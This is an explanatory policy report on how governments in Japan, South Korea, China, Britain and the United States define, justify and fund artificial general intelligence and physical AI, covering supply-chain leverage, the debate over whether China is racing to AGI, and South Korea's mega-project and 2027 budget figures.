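# National investment in artificial general intelligence and physical AI: the leverage governments expect and the uncertainty over timing

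## What governments mean by AGI, physical AI and leverage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, though there is no international agreement on what counts as AGI. Physical AI senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines; Chinese policy documents call it embodied AI. Governments in Asia, North America and Europe put public money into both, and many officials expect the spending to make their country hard to replace in future supply chains. However, a strong position in a technology does not by itself give a country power over the countries that buy it.

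### Artificial general intelligence

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the AI researcher Shane Legg coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it earlier. Most short definitions resemble the one in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, which defines AGI as systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. That definition is good enough for conversation but much less useful to an official who has to decide whether a contractor has delivered such a system.

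*S. 2604* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Mike Rounds in July 2025, would create an AGI committee in the Pentagon. Its definition of AGI covers systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". An auditor would struggle to apply "potential", since a system may have the potential to do something it currently fails at, and "most", since nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks from which to count a majority.

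Congress enacted a reworked version in the annual defence policy law in December 2025. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), gives the body a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, count the section among the most notable of the law's nearly two dozen AI provisions. It mentions AGI several times in the committee's duties but omits it from its list of definitions. The committee must develop a strategy for advanced AI with measurable goals to guide budgeting, and the Pentagon must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The section takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the defence law for 2019. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* defends that older definition on the grounds that a department needs a shared understanding of AI before it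 can plan, budget and buy. By that reasoning, the Pentagon still lacks the shared understanding of AGI it needs to budget for it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests for ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological map of human mental abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10 percent, and 100 percent is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's uneven results are still instructive, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

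This definition would be more useful to a lawyer than the Senate wording. But a ministry that paid in proportion to the score would owe 90 percent of the price for a system that could not retain anything it learned on the job, and such a system might be worth far less than that to an employer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects, which are presumably what a finance ministry wants. They also deliberately exclude motor skills and touch. A system could therefore score 100 percent without being able to pick up a cup, and a government could achieve AGI in this sense without getting any robots.

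Definitions of AGI measure different things, so they can disagree about the same system. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions that classify capabilities, apply human psychological tests or measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. It was left undecided under an economic definition, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour, and a sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question altogether. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and models have improved greatly since, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. The disagreement is harder to dismiss, because more evidence about a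 system does not settle what a government should measure.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves much open to dispute. A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly defined it instead as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The companies appear to have abandoned the clause by April 2026, when Microsoft published new terms that run its licence through 2032 and OpenAI's payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

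South Korean planners have also attached their deadlines to things they can check. The National AI Strategy Committee's action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), describes AGI as intelligence that learns and reasons by itself and comes close to the human level. It calls for a national superintelligence institute to work on AGI and other advanced AI. The deadlines for that task are a founding plan by the middle of 2026 and the institute's opening by the end of the year. Meeting them would not show whether the institute is getting closer to AGI, which depends on how AGI is defined.

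### Physical AI and its parts

Physical AI is more concrete than AGI. *Humanoid Robots Attracting Attention with Advances in Physical AI* (Tanabe, 2025), written for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, divides it into four areas of use: vehicles and other mobile machines, industry, services and daily-life support, and humanoid or general-purpose robots. Physical AI is more flexible than older automation because it has to work out its own movements from what it perceives. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a study from the German think tank MERICS, points out that most robots in Chinese factories are still fixed machines with a single purpose.

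Suppose someone in a warehouse asks a robot to take the blue box off a shelf. The robot's cameras capture the scene, lidar or radar measures distance, and an inertial unit tracks the robot's balance and orientation. Touch and force sensors register contact and load once the hand closes on the box.

An AI model turns this perception and the instruction into movement. One common design is the vision-language-action model, which Google DeepMind originated with RT-2. A language model interprets the camera images and the request, then outputs a robot action instead of a sentence. In April 2026 Chang and colleagues judged that Chinese teams still lacked a generalist model of this kind. Galbot, for example, had separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work.

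A world model predicts what an action will do, such as whether pulling a box off a shelf will drag the next one down with it. A robot can use such predictions to compare movements before making one, and developers can use them to create practice scenes. Many practitioners see world models as the way forward, but Chang and colleagues call the concept "broad and ill-defined". World Labs, in San Francisco, has a product that generates three-dimensional worlds from text and images, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun set up a Paris company, AMI Labs, to pursue a learning method of his own. South Korea's plan lists a world model among the core technologies to secure by 2030, and Congress put world models on the Pentagon committee's list of subjects. Officials therefore face some of the same difficulty defining the term as they do with AGI.

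Actuators produce movement. In a joint, an electric motor, typically with rare-earth magnets, drives a reducer, a gear that lowers speed and increases force. In a limb, a screw converts the motor's rotation into a straight push. Small errors in these parts matter a great deal when the task is to insert a cable or a tiny component.

Developers also need training data from real work, which is scarce. Language models learned from an enormous stock of existing text, but there is no comparable stock of touch, force and spatial data. Companies also struggle to share the data they have, because their robots and software differ. Some train on videos of people, others rely on simulation, and AgiBot, a Shanghai company, builds facilities where robots generate data by working through different scenarios. Governments can help without providing funding. The Asia Business Daily's *'Special Act on Physical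 AI' Proposed Ahead of Jensen Huang's Visit* (2026) describes a South Korean bill that would let companies use raw personal data to train robots, on condition that they destroy it five years after collection. The bill would also set up test zones and provide some training data for free.

The last part is the onboard chip. A robot holding a box cannot always wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so it has to do much of its computing onboard. The American company Nvidia sells modules for this under the name Jetson, and most major Chinese humanoid makers use Nvidia's products in some way. The modules compute quickly, but they have fairly low memory bandwidth and cannot connect to other chips, so they are a poor substitute for the processors that train models in data centres.

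### The AI supply chain

The supply chain for AI and robots runs roughly as follows:

- materials, such as rare earths for motor magnets
- components, such as sensors, motors, reducers, screws and batteries
- chips, for data centres and for the machines themselves
- computing, meaning the data centres and networks that put the chips to work
- energy, mostly electricity for those data centres
- data, including text, images and records of physical work
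- models, from robot control models to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time
- machines, such as finished robots and vehicles

The stages don't follow a strict order, because robots at the end of the chain produce data that developers need at earlier stages. Some stages have many suppliers and others very few. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that one government can restrict it.

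### Autonomy, indispensability and leverage

Strategic autonomy means that a country can keep operating when a foreign supplier or government cuts it off. Strategic indispensability means supplying something other countries need and cannot soon replace. Leverage is the ability to influence another country's decisions because that country would lose more than the one using the leverage if their supply relationship ended.

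Indispensability, leverage and autonomy can each exist without the other two. In a small town with one baker, the café needs his bread for its sandwiches and would take three months to find another source. This replacement time makes the baker indispensable. But he has no leverage over the café, because he sells it nearly everything he bakes. If he stopped delivering, the café would lose its sandwich trade for a season, while he would lose his business. He also lacks autonomy, because he buys all his flour from one mill. The café has leverage over him, but it isn't indispensable, since it supplies him with nothing he needs except money, and it isn't autonomous, since it would have to close if the town's only dairy stopped bringing milk. A family up the road grows its own wheat, bakes its own bread and sells none of it. The family has only autonomy, because nobody can cut it off and nobody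 would notice if it stopped baking.

Public programmes can aim at any of these. Shin & Kim's *수억 원대 외산 공장 솔루션, ‘국산 피지컬 AI’로 대체 본격화* (2026), a South Korean law firm's briefing, describes a test laboratory at the university KAIST that replaced foreign factory software with domestic technology, from the AI "brain" to the robot "muscle". If the system works in ordinary factories, it will give South Korean manufacturers more autonomy, because they will have less to fear from a foreign supplier, but it will not give foreign factories a reason to need South Korea.

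Germany and Japan have some leverage in physical AI because their companies make parts that robot makers need. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that the German company Schaeffler and the Japanese companies THK and NSK provide 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. Chinese robot makers depend on such parts, but Chinese suppliers are working to replace them, so the advantage lasts only until replacements are available. For AGI, CNAS argues that a state that built it would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance. The state would have to find valuable tasks that the system could do at a competitive cost, and it could still fail to turn the capability into power.

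### The instruments of public investment

Governments pay for these programmes in several ways, and the state ends up with something different each time.

| Instrument | What the state provides | What the state usually owns at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Some or all of a project's costs | No product; sometimes a claim to royalties |
| Equity stake | Capital for a company, directly or through a fund | Shares, or a share of the fund |
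| Computing purchase | Money for chips, servers or rented time | Ageing hardware, or nothing if it rented |
| Procurement | Payment for goods or services | The goods, and whatever software rights the contract grants |
| Loan or loan guarantee | Credit, or a promise to cover a default | A claim to repayment; with a guarantee, no asset and possibly a bill |
| Tax relief | A lower tax bill for firms that invest | Nothing |

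What a state gets for its money can depend on the details of the scheme. *2026년도 미래 판기술 프로젝트 사업 신규지원 대상과제 공고* (2026), a call for research proposals from South Korea's industry ministry (산업통상부), has a separate section on whether the state collects royalties. A purchase commitment is a form of procurement in which the state owns nothing until delivery, though the promise may help a supplier raise money before then. The Rounds bill listed purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees as possible ways to pay for AGI, but Congress left that list out of the enacted section.

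South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee wants the government to acquire at least 50,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, by the end of 2028, and to adopt domestic AI chips in stages by 2030. The state will own the graphics processors if it buys them outright, but they will lose much of their value within a few years. The plan also includes tax relief for private investment in data centres and vouchers for small manufacturers. In China, public venture funds back robotics companies, and some local governments pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts on humanoid robots, which then belong to the customer rather than the state.

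Leverage also depends less on ownership than the table might suggest. A large stake in a robot maker gives a government little leverage if buyers can go elsewhere. And a government can stop a chip company's exports without owning any shares in it, if the law allows. Chang and colleagues noted in April 2026 that American export controls had not focused on chips of the type used in Nvidia's Jetson modules, but that this could change as the chips become more powerful.

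## The reasons given in official plans and speeches

Governments usually give more than one reason for these programmes. Five recur in the plans and speeches of 2025 and 2026: economic growth and the shortage of workers, autonomy, indispensability, military security, and AGI as a goal in its own right. It helps to distinguish them because a robot can serve one without serving another. For example, an imported robot helps a nursing home that cannot find staff but does not increase the country's autonomy.

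### Growth and the shortage of workers

Japan has the clearest case for investing. Its population fell in 2024 for the fourteenth year in a row, Fortune (2026) reports, and its working-age population will probably shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) treats this decline as a reason to move early, since a country with so many unfilled jobs can expect large gains from machines that do the work. The plan puts the most emphasis on physical AI and "vertical AI", systems that firms build for one field, such as shipbuilding, using that field's records and know-how.

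Japanese officials expect modest growth from this. A footnote cites a projection that faster adoption of AI will raise total factor productivity growth (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) by 0.2 percentage points. A government that expected machines to match people at most kinds of work would presumably forecast far more.

Chinese planners make the labour argument more cautiously. The National People's Congress adopted the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English translation, the planners propose to use embodied AI in "sectors facing labor shortages or high-risk working conditions", where robots would displace the fewest willing workers. They also acknowledge "considerable pressure" on employment and aim to keep surveyed urban unemployment below 5.5 percent.

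South Korea's government links the growth argument to regional development. President Lee Jae Myung announced three "mega-projects" in June 2026, covering semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres. According to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), the government would put memory-chip plants in the south-west, suppliers of materials and components in the south-east, and data centres in the provinces. Lee promised an AI industrial revolution "led by regions".

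The shortage of workers is a better argument for using robots than for making them. A Japanese warehouse gains as much from a Chinese robot as from a Japanese one, if the robot works and its maker keeps supporting it. Japan's industry ministry hopes Japan will hold 30 percent of the world market for physical AI by 2040. To justify that target, it needs either an ordinary commercial case or one of the other reasons governments give.

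### Autonomy and indispensability

Japan's Cabinet Office pursues both aims under the name of open "AI Sovereignty". For autonomy, it wants the state to manage several AI models, so that the state can keep operating if one supplier drops out. It has built its own AI service for civil servants, GENAI, on this principle. For robots, it wants Japanese foundation models (broad models that developers adapt into more specialised ones), domestic robot makers, and a stronger supply of motors, speed reducers, sensors and batteries.

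Japan would share some of this autonomy with like-minded countries. The plan aims to secure the whole chain "from minerals to software" by dividing the work with them. This protects Japan from a rival much better than from an ally that decides to stop cooperating.

Japan is relying on three assets to make itself indispensable: equipment and materials for making chips, hardware for robots, and "field data", the records and unwritten know-how of its factories, hospitals and building sites. The first is the strongest, because foreign chipmakers already buy these goods and would be affected if supplies stopped. Field data is less proven. TechRadar reports that Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called the use of accumulated data the country's "winning strategy" and named elderly care, disaster response and the decommissioning of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant among the sources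 of that data.

For such data to make anyone abroad depend on Japan, firms must first record what their workers do and put the records into a common form. Developers must then use the records to train a model that works better than models trained elsewhere. Foreign customers must adopt that model and be unable to get the same result by recording their own workers. The first steps are already proving difficult. According to *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), a set of proposals from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, the data is scattered across companies, standards are immature, and firms worry about privacy law and trade secrets. The Cabinet Office is also concerned about secrecy, and wants companies to pool their data without letting sensitive information leak overseas.

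The party also warns that general-purpose models may eventually replace specialised ones, and concludes that Japan has to move fast. The warning is awkward for Japan's strategy, because decades of factory records would be worth much less if something like AGI arrived and could learn a trade from a short demonstration. By relying on field data, Japan is partly betting that general-purpose systems will need such data for a good while yet.

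The party is more open than the Cabinet Office about the purpose of indispensability. It wants Japan to become more indispensable "and wield influence", while the Cabinet Office writes of "negotiating power".

Lee used even stronger language, promising to start building an "irreplaceable" South Korea. His government called the next three years a critical window for global leadership in physical AI and aimed to make the country the world's top power in the field by 2030. The announcement, as Theresia reports it, gives no reason for choosing three years. The window would close in mid-2029, about a year before Lee's single term ends, so the political calendar may explain the choice as well as any forecast does.

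Some of Lee's measures also do more to make South Korea autonomous than to make it irreplaceable. The new data centres are to give priority to South Korean AI chips and software, which would reduce the country's reliance on foreign suppliers. Foreign buyers would rely on those chips only if they were good enough to sell abroad, and a guaranteed home market may or may not make them so. The memory-chip plants are a more direct route to irreplaceability, because data centres in other countries also need memory chips.

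Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, has made leverage an explicit aim. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, Kendall (2026) argued that a country that wants "true leverage" has to be a keystone of the world's technology, "an indispensable partner". She rejected complete self-sufficiency but wanted more control, partly because five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 percent a year before. She proposed to back British AI companies and work more closely with other "middle powers", and repeated the argument at London Tech Week in June 2026.

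Some of Kendall's examples support her argument better than others. She said that 5 percent of the world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, based on a forecast that the market will reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s. That would be good business, but a supplier with 5 percent of a market is usually easy to replace, unless its chips do something that the other 95 percent cannot. Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, is a much better example of a supplier that is hard to replace. Kendall also praised the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and promised that Britain and its partners would publish best practice on such testing. This probably earns Britain goodwill and a voice in setting standards, but Britain can't withhold testing methods from other countries once it has published them.

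China's planners want the country to be both self-reliant and indispensable to others. They want an "independent, controllable" base of hardware and software for AI, and they plan "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and other weak points. They also intend to strengthen China's advantages in rare earths. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the plan as an attempt to turn new technologies into growth and geopolitical leverage.

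China's list of priority parts includes the high-precision ball screw, a market that German and Japanese companies dominate. The Chinese and Japanese plans conflict here because Japan wants to become more indispensable in robot hardware, while China wants to stop depending on Japan. Even if both governments spend well, they may not both succeed. The ruling party in Tokyo argues that no country has to dominate every stage and that each can find its own place. That is true to a point, but Britain, China, Japan and South Korea are all backing their own AI chips, and each new supplier makes the others a little easier to replace.

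American officials have a similar aim. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described winning as a state in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". If other countries relied on American chips and software, they would need the United States in the way Lee wants them to need South Korea.

### Military security

Governments write less about military reasons, at least in public. According to the defence publisher Janes, China's outline prioritises the armed forces' transition to "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. Japan's plan has a single item on AI for defence and leaves the details to the defence ministry. Kendall called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and linked technology to Britain's duties in NATO.

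The Japanese plan gives much more space to cybersecurity. Officials want to use frontier models to find weaknesses in critical government systems before attackers do, and they expect to work with foreign governments and AI developers on this. The policy depends on continued access to the best models. For Japan those are foreign, so using them to improve security against hackers also reduces the country's autonomy.

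Japan's ruling party would secure autonomy in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, and use the world's best technology everywhere else. The military reason therefore mostly supports Japanese autonomy in a few areas, and does little to justify a programme for warehouse robots or a national attempt at AGI.

### AGI as a goal

Japan's plan sets no AGI goal, and its English text never mentions AGI, although it refers repeatedly to "highly capable frontier AI". The ruling party interviewed Shane Legg about AGI for its white paper, but the party considers a domestic general-purpose model "strategically insufficient" by itself. Kendall did not mention AGI in her speech at the Royal United Services Institute either, but she said that AI models had surpassed "PHD level intelligence".

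South Korea is more direct. The government plans a national institute to work on AGI, and on 27 August 2026 it held a strategy meeting under the theme "The Dawn of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Era". The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called that era "an inevitable future", according to a machine translation of Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming*. A professor from KAIST recommended more computing, data and post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of data. He also suggested that public bodies use South Korean models so that the resulting data could improve the models. Two other professors discussed how to share the costs and benefits of AI and how it would affect work, health care and education.

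Only the first of the three presentations was about building anything. If AGI will arrive whatever South Korea does, the country needs plans for its labour market and hospitals, but inevitability is a weak reason to build AGI. Paying for a domestic version takes a further argument, such as the autonomy argument that foreign suppliers might refuse to sell access, or the growth argument that most of the profit will go to the owners of the models.

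The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most ambitious US proposal in November 2024. It recommended that Congress fund a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In December 2025 Congress instead chose a Pentagon committee to plan for advanced AI.

The reasons behind American policy have also shifted between presidents. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would keep a lasting advantage. If all three are true, slowing a rival by even a year could be decisive, and the administration tried to slow China by using its need for advanced chips. Some officials under President Trump rejected the first belief. Sriram Krishnan, a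 White House adviser, dismissed the belief that AGI was close as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". If there is no imminent AGI to reach first, it makes more sense to sell American technology as widely as possible, and the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 takes this approach. AI has advanced very quickly since Krishnan's remark, and his claim that the idea had been proven wrong now looks premature.

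### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Americans who argue for a race to AGI assume that China is also racing. Much of the dispute over that assumption concerns a clause in China's 15th Five-Year Plan that encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a commenter in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, has appeared in China's AI plans since 2017, and prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

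The translation changes the meaning a good deal. A model that drafts letters, checks invoices and answers customers is general-purpose, but it may be far from matching a human at most tasks. The writer Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), explains that "general" in the Chinese term refers to the range of uses for the tool, while American definitions usually compare the system with human intelligence. She adds that the Chinese government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. She thinks Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but not urgent.

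Costigan considers the clause about pathways the closest the plan comes to AGI. Another candidate is the planners' proposal, in a box on brain science, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", but the phrase comes at the end of a list of research on brain diseases and neural activity, and it raises the same translation problem.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (autumn 2025) makes the opposing case. Its best evidence comes from cities and institutes. The Beijing government and national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, a mission that seems to go beyond office software. In 2023 the city adopted measures for pooling computing power, testing AGI and exploring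 new paths towards it. Shanghai followed in 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into subfields.

The case is weaker at the national level. Jamestown argues that the State Council's AI+ policy of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, "codified AGI-linked targets". Transformer says the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The targets cover capabilities such as AI agents and scientific models, some of which Jamestown calls "AGI-adjacent". Jamestown also finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping that did not use the term. Some of its local evidence could support either side. For example, an Inner Mongolia contest for "general artificial intelligence" applications drew more than 120 companies, which seems more like a search for useful products than for human-level AI.

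Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a U.S. House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He described a policy of using AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (Chan, 2026). Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which any serious state programme to reach AGI by the American route would need to do. The Five-Year Plan does include feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, as well as a national computing network. According to Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, the network's main purpose is to send work to underused data centres and get more out of the chips China already has.

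All of this assumes that the way to AGI is to train ever larger language models on ever more chips. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, disagree. They argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. On this view, a system becomes generally intelligent partly by acting in the world, so robots are a way to develop AGI as well as to apply it. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that China is backing embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

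The Five-Year Plan lists embodied AI among the industries of the future, beside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. It calls for shared training environments for robots, training that combines simulation with the real world, and faster commercialisation of humanoids. It also calls for models with a "large brain" and a "small brain", which roughly means one part that decides what to do and another that controls movement. The plan mentions general AI in the same sentence as embodied AI.

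If Zhu and Yao are right, the lack of one giant computing programme is weak evidence about China's intentions, and some of its spending on robots is also spending on AGI. But almost any robot subsidy could then count as evidence that China is pursuing AGI, even though commercial motives already explain why a city would help a factory buy robot arms. Funding for research on how robots learn entirely new tasks would be stronger evidence, as would public tests of general ability, which Beijing's 2023 measures called for.

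Jacob Stokes's study for CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach and finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This mixed view fits the evidence better than a simpler one, since some Chinese institutes and companies are openly trying to build AGI with public support, while the national plans give far more space to applying AI.

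### Who promoted the race

Transformer goes further and argues that American companies sold Washington on the idea of a race because it served their interests. Its earliest example about AGI is from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

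Other companies used China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition and similar technology would leave America behind Chinese competitors. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have required safety tests for powerful models. In 2024 its opponents warned, on a website run with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The Wire China calls the story of a race to AGI powerful but misleading.

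This is good evidence that companies found the story useful, but weaker evidence that the story is false. A company can profit from a true warning, and Transformer grants that some advocates sincerely believe the story. Even if companies did persuade Washington that it was in a race, they disagreed about which policies should follow. Anthropic argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

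Those who believe that China and the United States are in an AI race can cite China's own official language. The economist Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan and the American AI Action Plan both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. Chinese planners write of "fierce international competition" and use military metaphors, and the American plan aims at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". American Affairs calls Beijing's desire to lead in AI "beyond dispute", but finds that Beijing measures success differently. Jamestown's evidence on cities and institutes also supports the race view, although it appeared before the Transformer article and does not address that article's claims about lobbying.

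China and the United States are plainly competing in AI, and Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months, according to AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. It argues that this closeness makes a lasting breakaway lead unlikely for either country. A race for markets and influence can therefore be real even if a race to a single winning invention is not. Competing for markets and influence would justify steady support for industry, but only a race to a single invention would justify a Manhattan Project, and there is little evidence of such a race in Chinese policy.

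A mistaken belief in the second race could still help to start it. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Stokes doubts that AGI is Beijing's main goal, but he recommends, in a text that Chinese officials can also read, that Washington rehearse ways to stop China from developing it and prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first.

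### The audiences for plans and speeches

Official texts are good evidence of what a government wants particular people to believe or do. Kendall talked about hard power to a defence think tank. Twelve days earlier, in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, she had praised the self-driving company Wayve, her host for the evening, as "the global leader in embodied AI for autonomous driving". Lee gave his briefing with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group beside him. Japan's plan is mostly a list of tasks with the responsible ministries in brackets, so its most important readers are probably civil servants.

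Such signals can have effects before governments spend any money. Charles Sun, of the Yale School of Management, describes in the DigiChina forum how the Chinese company Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. But companies respond to what they think officials will reward, which may differ from what officials privately believe about AGI. Few readers of a plan can tell when, or whether, its drafters expect AGI.

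Readers cannot tell from a stated aim how much a government will spend on it or whether it will succeed. Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, calls China's Five-Year Plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Japan's ruling party has campaigned since 2023 to create "the world's most AI-friendly society", but the Cabinet Office acknowledges that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in both AI use and private AI investment.

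## What budgets show about the size and direction of the spending

Governments tend to announce these programmes with a headline total that often combines public money with private pledges and covers many years. To compare these totals, a reader has to separate public from private money, divide by the number of years, and exclude spending on anything other than AGI or physical AI. The published totals for South Korea's mega-projects, for example, differ by more than 3,000 trillion won. At the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), 1,000 trillion won is about $750 billion.

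### Three totals for the same announcement

President Lee presented the mega-projects at a briefing on the afternoon of 29 June 2026. That morning, Seo and Moon (2026), in *Lee unveils '3 mega-projects' for semiconductors, AI and robots*, reported an expected investment of 2,000 trillion won over ten years. After the briefing, Yang (2026), in *South Korea unveils massive tech projects*, put the total at nearly 5,000 trillion won. Other outlets reported 1,558 trillion won.

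Most of the difference comes from the companies' promises at the briefing. Samsung's chairman promised more than 2,600 trillion won, which is more than the morning's estimate for the entire plan. SK Group's chairman promised 1,100 trillion for chip plants and 1,000 trillion for data centres. The three promises add up to 4,700 trillion, which is probably where "nearly 5,000" comes from. But Samsung's promise covers its investment across the country, including batteries and other components, so the larger total includes a good deal of spending that has little to do with the mega-projects.

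The figure of 1,558 trillion is harder to explain. It is probably the total of a list of projects, because it is so exact. Since it is well below Samsung's promise alone, the list must have left out much of what Samsung plans to spend.

Adding more of the day's figures to the total would probably count some money twice. Bae, the science minister, said the country would invest 1,000 trillion won in AI data centres by 2035. SK promised the same amount for data centres, so the two figures may be largely the same money. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, announced 800 trillion won of corporate investment in a chip cluster in the south-west. Seo and Moon had expected about 500 trillion that morning. Samsung and SK are the companies building there, so their promises probably include this money too.

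The only public sum in Yang's account is 30 trillion won over 15 years to support the chip industry. That is 2 trillion won a year, or about $1.5 billion, and makes up 0.6 percent of the June total of 5,000 trillion won. Because the money is for chips, none of it counts as spending on AGI or physical AI. The state does plan to spend on robots and AI models, but the June total doesn't indicate how much.

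Converting the total into dollars adds another difficulty. Yang converted 5,000 trillion won to $3.25 trillion, using June's exchange rate. The won then rose, and at December's rate the same amount would be about $3.8 trillion. A reader who saw only the dollar figures might mistake the difference for half a trillion dollars in new pledges.

### The 2027 budget

A national budget is a better source because it covers public money for a single year. South Korea's National Assembly approved the country's 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, Oh (2026) reports in *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*. The total is 825 trillion won, 4.1 trillion more than the government requested. The vote was 181 to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to 조 (2026) in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*.

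The government's proposal included 21.3 trillion won, about $16 billion, for the three mega-projects. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) reports that this is 97.2 percent more than in 2026. The final amount may differ slightly. The parties argued most about the Future Response Fund, a new fund for growth industries, young people and the regions, and cut its projects from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion won before the vote.

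Research accounts for little of the rise, as South Korea is mainly increasing its spending on building facilities and putting technology to use. The proposal included 5.8 trillion won for research and development in the mega-projects, up from 4.9 trillion in 2026, according to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026). If both figures use the same definition of the mega-projects, research spending grew by 0.9 trillion won and other spending on them by nearly 10 trillion, from about 5.9 trillion to 15.5 trillion. The budget minister, Park Hong-geun, listed the other uses as chip production capacity, demonstration projects, power, water and industrial sites.

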